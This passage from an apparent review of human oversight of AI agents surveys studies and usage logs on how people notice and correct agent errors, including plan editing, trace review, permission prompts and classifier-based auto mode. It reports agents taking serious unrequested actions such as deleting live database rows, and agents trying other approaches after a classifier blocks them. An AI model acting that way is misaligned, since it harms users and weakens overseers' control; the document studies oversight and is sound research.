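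He and colleagues also found that participants pressed the plan editor's delete button 394 times, the add button 183 times and the split button 126 times. Deleting a step takes one click, while adding one also means writing it, and splitting was the obvious repair for the currency plan. People may therefore have preferred the easiest edit. But some participants found the plans far too detailed, which is a reason to delete steps regardless of effort. The counts also leave out changes that people typed directly into a step.

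During execution, the pattern reversed. People overrode an action 445 times and sent written feedback 254 times, although an override meant filling in a form. They may have preferred overrides because the agent carried them out exactly as specified, whereas after written feedback it tried again and the person had to check the new attempt. If so, people were considering the total effort of getting a correct action, including checking it, and not just the effort of making the correction.

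The study has limits. Participants received a bonus of only five pence for each good plan or correct result, and they couldn't return to the plan once execution had begun. Current agents would make fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5-turbo on tasks this simple, so the error rates are out of date. The currency result depends less on the model, because a person who can only replace actions can't restore a missing one.

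### Answering questions before the work starts

A more recent experiment suggests that people seldom edit plans even when they are given an editor. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, asked 24 people to do one spreadsheet task with a plan mode and another with an agent that started work immediately. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only 10 of the 24 changed the first plan, and only 2 did so directly in the editor. Still, 14 praised being able to edit or rearrange the steps.

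Plan mode moved corrections to an earlier stage. With it, participants sent an average of 1.4 messages to refine the finished spreadsheet, compared with 2.2 without it. But they took longer overall, 10.4 minutes compared with 8.8, and produced much the same spreadsheets.

The shift seems to have happened mainly because the agent asked questions before it wrote the plan. Participants answered 88 of its 99 questions, and these answers contained 44% of the requirements they expressed in plan mode. Only about 8% of the requirements came in response to the plan itself. When the agent asks about a gap, the person doesn't have to notice it themselves. If the agent in the Lisbon example had asked whose spending limits applied, the administrator could have prevented the budget error in a few words. But an agent that has confidently opened the wrong profile has no reason to ask, so questions are most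 useful for errors about which the agent has some doubt.

Kumar and colleagues could not measure errors, because tasks such as drawing up a personal budget or choosing a film have no right answer. Nearly all the participants were new to spreadsheet agents, and they had only about 15 minutes per task. The researchers work at Microsoft, which has since added a plan mode to its own spreadsheet agent.

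### Correcting one step at a time

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes Pista, an agent designed to make corrections easier while the work is under way. Pista stops after each step that changes data or formulas or affects later decisions, shows the formula it used, and explains what it did. The user can ask about the step or type a correction that applies only to that step. If later steps depend on the change, Pista redoes them in a new branch and keeps the old version so the user can go back.

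Sixteen people did one financial task with Pista and another with an ordinary agent, which was the same agent without these features. The ordinary agent made all its changes at once and then summarised them. Corrections to a single step in Pista averaged 13 words, compared with 28 for messages to the ordinary agent. At the typing speed assumed earlier for the 30-word message, this saves about 25 seconds per correction. Participants also sent fewer messages with Pista, though Sabouri and colleagues give two different averages for it, 3.18 and 2.19, compared with 4.00 for the ordinary agent.

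Participants met only slightly more of the task requirements with Pista (53%) than without it (50%). They found an average of 2.12 problems per session with Pista and 1.75 without it, but Sabouri and colleagues report no significance test for this difference, and the count includes problems that the tool detected. The clearest gain was in understanding, since participants gave significantly fuller explanations of what Pista had done.

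These figures fit the prediction that easier corrections alone won't help people find many more silent errors. They support it only weakly, because 16 people are too few to rule out a moderate improvement and because Pista was also meant to make errors easier to notice. However, only 6 of the 16 participants used the formula display, probably the best place to look for a silent error, while 15 used the branches.

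Sabouri and colleagues argue instead that once an agent works in visible steps, the remaining effort lies in wording the correction rather than finding where to make it. That may be true of the problems participants noticed, but nearly half the requirements remained unmet, and the results don't show how many of these failures participants had noticed but couldn't fix. One participant said that trusting Pista more meant there was less need to be thorough. This is only one person's remark, but it suggests that a convenient interface could reduce checking by increasing trust, even if it takes up none of the user's attention.

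An interface can also let users correct deep errors by making the agent's assumptions editable. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues, 2024) presents two systems that do this. The "phasewise" system lists its assumptions about the data for the whole task, then shows a complete plan, then writes all the code. The "stepwise" system divides the task into smaller goals and shows the assumptions and code for each goal before moving to the next. In both, the user can correct an assumption, such as the units in a column, before the system writes code that relies on it.

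Eighteen people used both systems and an ordinary chat interface, which displayed its assumptions but didn't let the user edit them. The researchers chose and altered the data so that the AI would fail without help, and it failed in all ten trial runs of every task on each system. In one dataset, they capitalised only the first tag in each list, so that a case-sensitive comparison would treat the same tag as two different ones. Such an error is easy to miss because the program can still run and produce a plausible table. Sabouri and colleagues report a significant improvement in people's sense of control, compared with sending a new prompt for the whole task.

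People can feel in control and still miss errors, and the procedure would have hidden most of the errors that participants missed. Whenever participants thought they had finished, the experimenter compared their result with the correct one and, if it was wrong, offered up to two hints, matching the two problems planted in each task. This was a sensible way to study how people make corrections, but outside the laboratory nobody tells a supervisor that a silent error remains.

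### Less time spent inspecting

Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) found in *Cocoa* that easy editing can change how people divide their time. Their system, also called Cocoa, puts an agent's plan inside the document where a researcher is working. The researcher can edit a step or its results, run the steps one at a time, or take over a step from the agent. Sixteen researchers each worked on two open questions from their own projects, one with Cocoa and the other with a chat interface that used the same underlying agent.

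In sessions of about 25 minutes, participants spent 54% of the time (13 or 14 minutes) inspecting results in the chat interface, compared with 34% (about 8 minutes) in Cocoa. They spent almost four minutes improving results in Cocoa, up from under a minute in the chat interface. They found Cocoa easier to steer, but rated the two systems about equally useful.

Feng and colleagues see this as a welcome move from passive reading to active steering. The timings also fit the explanation that easy edits drew attention away from inspection. Participants worked on their own research questions, so there was no answer key for checking whether they missed more errors. Inspection may also have taken less time because Cocoa presented results step by step.

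Several participants did use Cocoa to catch mistakes before they spread. Two of them checked the agent's list of papers before letting it continue, and one explained that changing an early step later would mean rerunning the steps after it. The effort of redoing work encouraged people to correct errors early. In the earlier image-editing example, the same effort discouraged the user from fixing early errors, but only because the user didn't check until the end.

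### What people choose to edit

Epperson, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, gave people an unusually wide choice of corrections. Their tool, AGDebugger, is for developers working with several agents that message one another. A user can rewrite any earlier message and restart the agents from that point, which combines a rollback with a free-text correction. The user can also change an agent's standing instructions or the model it runs on.

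In the first part of the study, six people looked for errors in two failed runs by a team of five agents. They used AGDebugger for one run and a simpler version without resets for the other. The records of the runs were more than 6,000 words long. People had 15 minutes per run and spent about 10 of them reading before they tried their first edit. Their descriptions of the errors were equally good with both versions, so being able to reset the agents didn't seem to help or hinder them in finding errors, though six people is a small sample.

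In the second part, eight other people received a list of the errors and had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer. Even with the list, only two succeeded. Several participants changed a message and then couldn't tell whether the agents were following the change. These results suggest that a person's correction often doesn't work, at least with the agents of the time, although the inspection rule assumes that it does.

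The eight people made 24 edits, 14 of which made an instruction more specific. For example, the web-browsing agent had been told only to find the baseball player with the most walks, and one participant told it instead to sort the table of statistics and read off the first row. Five of the other edits simplified an instruction, and five changed the plan. Nobody changed an agent's standing instructions or its model. Participants seemed worried about breaking something they didn't understand, and Epperson and colleagues suspect that editing a message is also a quicker first thing to try.

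Only some of these edits were shallow corrections, even though the overall pattern looks like a preference for them. Many later steps rely on an instruction given near the start of a run, so rewriting it can repair a deep error. Both successful participants edited early messages. One told the agents to use code instead of searching the web, and the other simplified the plan by having them sort the table first. Changing the standing instructions helps mainly over many runs, and each participant had only one run to fix.

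Cocoa's users edited 28 of the 86 steps in their plans, added 12 and deleted 4. Each step produced an average of 12.9 papers, authors or other items, of which users deleted an average of 2.1. They accepted most of what the agent proposed, but we can't tell whether they accepted too much without knowing how many of the untouched steps and items were wrong.

### Which channels remain to be compared

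Several of these experiments vary more than one feature at a time, so they cover fewer pairs of channels than one would expect from the number of experiments. The table lists the closest comparisons.

| Comparison | Closest experiment | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Plan edit and correction of single actions | He and colleagues; Chen and colleagues, for whole strategies | Each stage exposes different errors |
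| Plan edit and free text after the work | Kumar and colleagues | Plan mode also asked questions; the tasks had no right answers |
| Free text for one step and for the whole task | Sabouri and colleagues | Pista also explained its steps and kept earlier versions |
| Rollback and no rollback | Epperson and colleagues | Six people; the simpler version lacked other features too |
| Veto and any other channel used by people | None | Anthropic compared people with a classifier |
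| Pause and any other channel | None | People have to be watching the agent |

The override in He and colleagues' experiment is close to a veto, but it also lets the person supply the right action. None of the experiments covered here compared a refusal alone with a written correction, or a rollback with a plan edit.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) comes closest to testing pausing. In the study, people watched an agent use websites with manipulative designs. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they were supervising the agent. They often avoided it by abandoning the task when the agent did something unexpected. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its browser, and they often missed actions as a result.

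None of these experiments changed only the effort of making a correction. Zhou and colleagues changed the timing of checks and kept the one-click correction the same, while Dissanayake and colleagues changed how visible the defects were. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues came closer to isolating the effort of noticing errors. People found errors faster with their redesigned trace, but their final judgements weren't meaningfully more accurate. People may therefore not use the time they save to look for more errors.

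An experiment could isolate the effect of correction effort by showing all participants the same plan, trace and approval prompts, with the same planted errors. One group could refuse an action by pressing a single key, while the other would also have to type a reason. The experimenters would then count the errors in the plan that each group left uncorrected.

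## Experiments on errors that show and errors that do not

The experiments described so far mostly changed what people could do about an error. Others kept the means of correction the same and changed how the error appeared, or recorded separately whether people noticed an error and whether they fixed it. If people fix nearly everything they notice, making correction easier can help only by getting them to look for errors more.

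### Programmers who could correct anything

Dissanayake and colleagues began by interviewing 12 regular users of generative AI. Several deliberately checked less when the stakes were low or time was short, and one called this a "discipline problem" rather than a lack of awareness. Others realised only afterwards that their checking had lapsed. One started checking again when an AI system cited an article that didn't exist. Another described long exchanges made up mostly of replies such as "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this". Those corrections took almost no effort to write, and the person sent them without thinking about how the AI was reaching its result.

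In the experiment that followed, 36 people with at least basic Python skills each did six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks. In another two, its code had a silent defect, meaning that it broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. In the remaining two, the code failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants could always edit the code by hand, run it on their own examples, reread the requirements and send the agent messages. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

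One task was to add up each member's charges and subtract any refunds. The silent defect made the program ignore refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would expose the error, because the total should have been zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not. The error was shallow as well as silent, because fixing it took a small change within one function.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate ranged from 1 in 12 for a task about class timetables to 9 in 12 for the billing task.

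Dissanayake and colleagues report no comparable rate for the flagged defects, and one would mean little because participants couldn't move on until the checks passed. The flagged defects were also cruder. In the timetable task, the silent defect merged classes that ran back to back, while the flagged one made the function return nothing, which many people would have spotted without a failed check. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people often miss silent defects, but it can't show how much a failed check helps. Measuring that would require the same timetable error in both conditions, with a check that caught it in only one.

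### Where the silent defects got through

Dissanayake and colleagues used messages, test runs and edits to trace how far each participant got with each silent defect.

| How the task ended | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the required check alone | 6 |
| The participant made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| The participant tested a relevant risk, but not one that could expose the defect | 5 |
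| The participant produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| The participant resolved the defect | 28 |

In 39 of the 43 unresolved tasks, the participant never recognised the defect. Participants who recognised a defect usually fixed it. They resolved 26 of the 30 defects they found through a targeted check, and two more without such a check.

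If participants had fixed every defect they recognised, they would have resolved 32 instead of 28. If they had recognised all 71 and fixed them at the same rate, they would have resolved about 62, though this estimate is probably too high because the people who missed defects may also have been worse at repairing them. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

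In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did something beyond the required check, but often something vague, such as asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In the other six, they accepted a passing check as enough. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, report a similar habit among experienced developers, some of whom treat test results as a guarantee that the code is correct.

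### What made people look harder

After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They resolved 51% of the silent defects in the second half, up from 28% in the first. They made extra checks about as often as before, in just over 90% of tasks, but recognised the defect in 54% of tasks instead of 31%. The editor and the agent hadn't changed, so easier correction can't explain the improvement. Practice may account for some of it. Participants may also have come to think errors were more likely, which makes looking more worthwhile under the inspection rule. One participant said the results had suggested "there might be a trap in the questions".

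A visible failure may have had a similar but brief effect. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the defect came in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a task with correct code came in between.

The second figure comes from only six people. The tasks in the two positions also differed, though the gap remained after adjusting for their difficulty. The counts are also slightly inconsistent. The two groups contain 13 successes, but the reported rate for all silent defects after a visible failure, 40% of 35, implies 14. If the missing success belongs among the 11, the lower rate would double. Overall, participants did about as well before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

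If the effect is real, it works against the budget argument. Fixing a visible error uses up attention, but it also reminds the person that the agent makes mistakes. Frequent small corrections could then make the person check more carefully, at least until the agent gets something right.

Participants' confidence ratings were almost no help in identifying missed defects. In 34 of the 43 unresolved tasks (79%), participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost one point more thorough for the defect they caught.

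Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. The five-minute difference overstates the time needed to notice the defect because it includes fixing the code and testing it again. Spending longer also did not guarantee success. Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the timetable task, compared with 6.1 on the billing task, but only one in 12 resolved the timetable defect. The share of time without typing was 62% when people resolved a defect and 43% when they did not, which fits the idea that much of the work was reading and thinking.

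People might check work more carefully when it matters more to them. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't call for as much effort. But serious errors may also be harder to see. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, showed 73 experienced users descriptions of ways an agent can fail. The failures they rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. The study collected opinions about scenarios and didn't measure what people missed, and someone who has never noticed a failure can only guess how noticeable it is. Still, if the users are right, people will often overlook an agent's most serious mistakes, such as a security flaw that reaches committed code.

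### Judging code with nothing to fix

The programmers in that experiment had to repair the errors they found, which might have discouraged some of them from looking. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) removed repair from the task in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. They showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an assertion written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that states something that should be true of the function's result. Half of the assertions in the test set were wrong. Participants only had to say whether each assertion was correct, so rejecting one took no more work than accepting it.

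They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. In the most extreme example, 92% accepted a correct assertion about a function that finds the elements common to two lists, but only 10% rejected an incorrect one about the same function. The incorrect assertion worked on most lists but failed when the first list contained duplicates.

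Participants took an average of 123 seconds when they caught an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they wrongly accepted one. They didn't have to fix anything, so this difference reflects the effort of noticing an error more directly than the five minutes in the programming tasks. Some of the extra time may have gone into confirming a suspicion, since ten programmers who thought aloud in a follow-up often used a counterexample to confirm an error they already suspected.

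Explanations in ordinary language didn't make participants more accurate. Explanations that left out part of what an assertion required made them less accurate than exact explanations did, and more confident than no explanation did. More experienced programmers did no better than others, unlike in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues. The functions were only a few lines long, yet people missed half the errors even though they didn't have to correct them. The effort of correcting errors therefore can't be the only reason people miss silent ones.

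### Reviewing what an agent did

An agent's trace is much longer than a function, and a wrong assumption can be anywhere in it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies on how people find errors in the traces of Magentic-UI. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, people supervised three tasks at once. They could edit the plan, take over the browser, refuse consequential actions and send messages. The final result was still wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

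In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Both then asked for residents' prices, but the agent didn't provide them.

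Like the wrong budget in the Lisbon example, the residency assumption looked plausible, and the rest of the calculation depended on it. Some people noticed a possible problem but let it go. One saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

The second study tested three ways of summarising a trace. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked each claim to a screenshot, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants judged finished answers and could always open the full trace.

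| Summary | Wrong answers that participants judged correctly | Average time per answer, right or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 391 seconds |
| Text with citations | 52% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 525 seconds |

Each summary was tested on its own three tasks, so differences in task difficulty could explain some or all of this pattern. The participants' reasons may be more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable, but a sensible list of steps can contain a wrong fact, and the flowchart showed little except the steps. People using the specification also went back to the full trace more often, which may be one reason they took longer.

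For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues attached the specification to the full trace and linked each requirement and assumption to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the usual one. They were right 77% of the time with the new interface (37 of 48 judgements) and 73% of the time with the usual one (35 of 48).

The published averages imply that participants caught the same number of wrong answers with either interface, 13 of 24. The gain of two correct judgements came from participants accepting two right answers that they had rejected with the usual interface.

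People who caught an error with the new interface did so in 230 seconds on average, down from 271. When they missed one, their confidence was 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6. Both differences are uncertain, because the confidence interval for the time saved includes zero and the one for the rise in confidence only just excludes it. The study may also have understated the interface's benefit, because participants could use the web freely and many did the task themselves.

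These results conflict with the inspection rule's assumption that a person who looks will find the error. If the administrator in the Lisbon example had only a 13 in 24 chance of finding the wrong budget, reading the clearer trace would save an average of 88 seconds, down from 162. Since the trace takes 120 seconds to read, reading it would no longer save time overall. Cutting the correction from 60 seconds to 2 would raise the saving only to 97 seconds. The results don't contradict the prediction that people look more often when looking takes less time, because everyone had to judge every answer.

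### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* compares overseeing an agent with doing the task oneself. Dark patterns are designs that push users towards choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked consent box. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, doing another eight. Each website contained one dark pattern. While watching, participants let the recording play if they approved of what the agent was doing and skipped the rest if they objected.

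The reported improvement in 14 of the 16 tasks includes four in which everyone avoided the manipulation both alone and as an overseer, so avoidance rose in only ten tasks. It fell in the other two. Much of the improvement also came from the agent, as Operator had avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns in earlier tests without a person. At least 90% of overseers avoided each of those 11, but they could do so just by letting the agent continue.

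With the other five, Operator had stopped to ask the user, so the results depend more on the overseer's judgement.

| Dark pattern | Avoided it alone | Avoided it as overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default setting | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Misleading demand to register | 40% | 25% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |

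Only about 11 people saw each design in each condition, so one person changes a rate by roughly nine percentage points. Even so, the gains for default settings and confusing questions are large. But two-thirds of overseers missed the disguised information, although they could object just by skipping the recording. An extra item in the shopping cart was far easier to catch. Seventy per cent of people working alone noticed and removed it, because the cart obviously differed from what they had meant to buy.

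Overseers who abandoned a task at the first surprise stayed safe even if they hadn't identified the manipulation, but they left the task undone.

Overseeing the agent also narrowed what people paid attention to. They said they had not noticed a manipulative design 66% of the time when overseeing and 59% of the time when working alone. Some looked only at the product the agent had picked. One accepted the agent's choice of bin bags and later, back on the website, thought they might be too small. Thirteen participants had to guess why the agent had made its choices, which took their attention away from the website.

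Participants almost always examined an action when the agent asked them to confirm it. They oversaw only eight short tasks with few requests for confirmation, so approval fatigue had little chance to develop. This may explain the apparent conflict with Anthropic's experiment, where testers stopped few dangerous commands and even fewer late in a session.

### When someone else points out the error

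The study that most clearly separates noticing errors from repairing them tested AI agents rather than people. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had agents write programs that would run on their own, with built-in checks to report problems. They then changed the programs' environment so that many of them failed. Afterwards they called the agent back for every failure, including those its checks had missed, without telling it what had changed.

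The checks written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, missed more than half of the failures in four of the five settings. Codex could still repair nearly all the failures its checks had missed, including 69 of 77 in the arcade game Seaquest and all 37 in a simulated online service. Two weaker models mostly failed to repair the online service even when called on to do so. Noticing failures was therefore the main obstacle only for a model that could repair them.

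People face a similar limit. In the AGDebugger study, only two of eight people steered the agents to the right answer, even with a list of the errors. Those errors were spread across a long run by five agents, while each silent defect in the programming experiment was in a single function. So noticing an error may be almost the whole difficulty when it is confined to one function, but when errors are spread across a long run, people may also struggle to find a correction that works.

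Checking whether a correction worked also takes effort. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) describes people who could state clearly what they wanted from an AI system but couldn't understand the code it returned. A shorter way to state the correction wouldn't have helped them understand the code.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the effort needed to express a correction. Dissanayake and colleagues gave every participant the same editor and agent, Kaufman and colleagues asked for no corrections, and the overseers in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* could only continue or skip. The experiments show that people miss many silent errors even when correction is easy or not required. They can't show whether people would look for errors even less if they expected each one to take ten minutes to correct.

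An experiment with people could borrow the method that Cao and colleagues used. Participants would supervise an agent with either an easy or a laborious way to correct it, and the experimenters would count the errors each group noticed. They would then point out every missed error and ask participants to fix it. If the group with the laborious method noticed fewer errors, that would suggest that expecting a laborious correction discourages people from looking. A difference in how many errors the groups fixed would show how much the effort of correction deters people once they know what is wrong.

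## Usage logs of coding and web agents

Usage logs cover many thousands of sessions and show what people do in their own work, rather than in tasks that experimenters have chosen and planted with errors. But an error usually appears in a log only when the user reacts to it there. If the administrator in the Lisbon example tells the agent about the wrong date, researchers can count the message. If the administrator never notices the wrong budget, or rebooks the hotel on the hotel's website without telling the agent, the log looks the same as if the agent had made no mistake.

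### Refused commands and rejected plans

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts and 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. A plan takes much longer to read than a single command, so one would expect the opposite pattern if users mostly corrected whatever was quickest to check.

But these rates are per item, and plans are rare. In the logs collected for *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), coding agents made about two million tool calls but presented a finished plan only 2,966 times. At the rates for Claude Code, users would have rejected about 1,160 of those plans. They would have rejected as many commands if only one tool call in fifty had triggered an approval prompt. So users may well reject more commands than plans in total, even though they approve almost every command.

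A plan also contains more to object to. If a plan involves 16 separate choices and a person has a 3% chance of disliking each one, they will reject the plan 39% of the time. Many of these choices are matters of preference. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Someone who cares about the agent's approach but not about which commands it runs will reject plans more often than commands, even if the agent makes equally few mistakes in both.

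Rejecting a plan is also an ordinary way to revise it. According to *Choose a permission mode*, a page of Claude Code's documentation, the user can approve a plan or keep planning, which sends feedback to the agent for another round. If each round of feedback counts as a rejection, the rejection rate would be 39% even if users eventually approved every plan, after an average of 0.64 rounds. Anthropic doesn't say how it counts a plan that goes through several rounds.

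People who ask for a plan may also be more careful, or have more complicated tasks, than people who don't. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because in the spreadsheet experiment by Kumar and colleagues, everyone had to use plan mode for one task and 42% still changed the first plan.

The rejection rate for commands may be low because most commands are harmless. In an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), one group had to decide on all 18 of an agent's actions and refused 60% of the seven that went beyond what the user had asked for. Anthropic's paid testers, who each saw one dangerous command among many harmless prompts, stopped only 13.6% of those commands.

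The 3% refusal rate doesn't show which group real users resemble. Suppose users refuse only overreaching commands. If they refuse 60% of these, then 5% of all commands overreach. If they refuse only 13.6%, then 22% of all commands overreach, which seems far too high. But people also refuse harmless commands they don't want, so the true share of overreaching commands could be much lower in both cases. Anthropic interprets the high approval rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe commands.

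The two rejection rates are therefore poor evidence of how many errors people miss. They do show that people will read something fairly long and object to it when they have a good chance of finding something they want to change, which agrees with the inspection rule.

### Approvals given in advance

Many users turn off some or all permission prompts. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. About 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python to run any code, which gives the agent almost the same freedom. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. At some point, 62% had turned off permission prompts or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions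 started with the prompts turned off.

These settings make the 3% rejection rate harder to explain by the harmlessness of the commands alone. People tend to approve routine commands in advance, so the remaining prompts should be less routine and draw more refusals. But Anthropic had earlier reported that users accept 93% of prompts, so the rejection rate seems to have fallen. The users and the agent had both changed in the meantime, so people weren't necessarily reading less carefully.

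Having fewer prompts doesn't always help people judge the ones that remain. In the permission experiment, another group wrote rules for payments, outgoing messages, deletions and private data, choosing whether the agent should always ask, never act or go ahead. They answered an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. Yet 60% of the overreaching actions went through, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. Of the 148 that got through in the rule-writing group, participants approved 133 themselves and 15 went through automatically. This suggests that the number of decisions wasn't the main cause of careless approval.

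Claude Code has since replaced most prompts with automatic review by a classifier. Anthropic made this "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its main individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, and in October announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps on those plans. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode is the built-in default for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan from Claude Code version 2.1.283. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent normally tries another approach. The prompts return after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

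With automatic review, the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. This leaves people more attention for reading plans or results, but the logs don't show whether they use it that way. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, said automatic review is better than constant requests for approval, but pointed out that it still lets some dangerous commands through. Anthropic also warns that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of work on high-stakes infrastructure.

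Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety system had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and whether the user had explicitly asked for them. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

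However, flagged sessions may not represent all sessions. If the safety system flagged auto mode sessions three times as often as manual ones, auto mode would have the higher rate of detected harm overall, because three times 2.4% is 7.2%. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the risks they took. And "manual" approval may include commands that a user had approved in advance and never saw. The comparison gives some support to replacing habitual approval with a classifier, but little evidence about how a classifier compares with a person who reads every prompt.

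### Who interrupts the agent, and why

People who stop approving each action can still watch the agent and interrupt it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

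Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, users who stop approving each step are still overseeing the agent. But experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and new users start with settings that ask them to approve everything. The users who reach 750 sessions are also a selected group, because those who disliked the agent have left.

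Longer turns could also explain the increase. In Anthropic's later study of expertise, a novice's prompt led to about five actions and an expert's to about twelve. If the turns of new and experienced users differed in the same way, new users' 5% rate would mean one interruption per 100 actions, and experienced users' 9% rate would mean one per 133. Experienced users would then interrupt slightly less often for the same amount of work. This comparison is rough because the later study measured how well people knew their task, not how long they had used Claude Code.

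Many interruptions have nothing to do with errors. A model sorted 500,000 of them by reason, and these were the most common.

| Reason for interrupting | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing | 7% |
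| The user changed the requirements | 5% |

In the last three groups, which make up 19% of interruptions, the agent may have done nothing wrong. Even the first group combines the agent's mistakes with information the user had forgotten to give. An agent that hangs is also very easy to notice. None of the categories separates deep errors from shallow ones, so the rise from 5% to 9% could consist entirely of either.

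Developers' own accounts differ somewhat from the logs. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents, and 57% reported watching the agent's output and intervening when needed. They said they intervened most often because the agent had departed from the task's intent, scope or direction. These departures may well be deep errors. However, developers may remember a misunderstood task better than the many times they stopped an agent for being slow.

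Agents also stop on their own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping (35%) was to offer a choice between approaches.

In Baumann and colleagues' logs, by contrast, users interrupted Claude Code more often than it stopped to ask. It asked in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code it wrote. The researchers seem to have counted uses of a special question tool, so they may have missed questions that the agent asked in an ordinary reply.

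People may intervene less often because an agent has improved or because they are neglecting its errors. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, which suggests that the agent had improved.

### Corrections in words

Baumann and colleagues collected logs from open-source developers who chose to publish their sessions. The September 2026 version contains almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 user prompts from more than 700 code repositories. A model read each conversation and marked every prompt in which the user corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure.

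Users pushed back in this way after about 46% of prompts and interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. They used free text about ten times as often as they interrupted, although interrupting is much quicker. This is probably partly because free text can correct more and doesn't require watching the agent. But users also have to type something to continue when an agent finishes a turn, so adding a correction takes little extra effort, especially if it only reports that a button still doesn't work.

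The example corrections range from shallow to deep. One user pointed out a data field the agent had overlooked. Another reverted work that the agent had committed (saved to the project's permanent history) and asked for a completely different approach. Baumann and colleagues didn't classify the corrections by depth, so one can't tell from the 46% figure what share of them addressed a faulty assumption.

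Pushback was most common, at 74%, in two groups of prompts, those about visual interfaces and those about problems with version-control records. The first group fits the idea that people mostly correct what they can see, since a badly placed button is visible as soon as the user opens the page. But the rate for that group could also be high because people have strong preferences about how a page should look, or because agents are worse at this kind of work.

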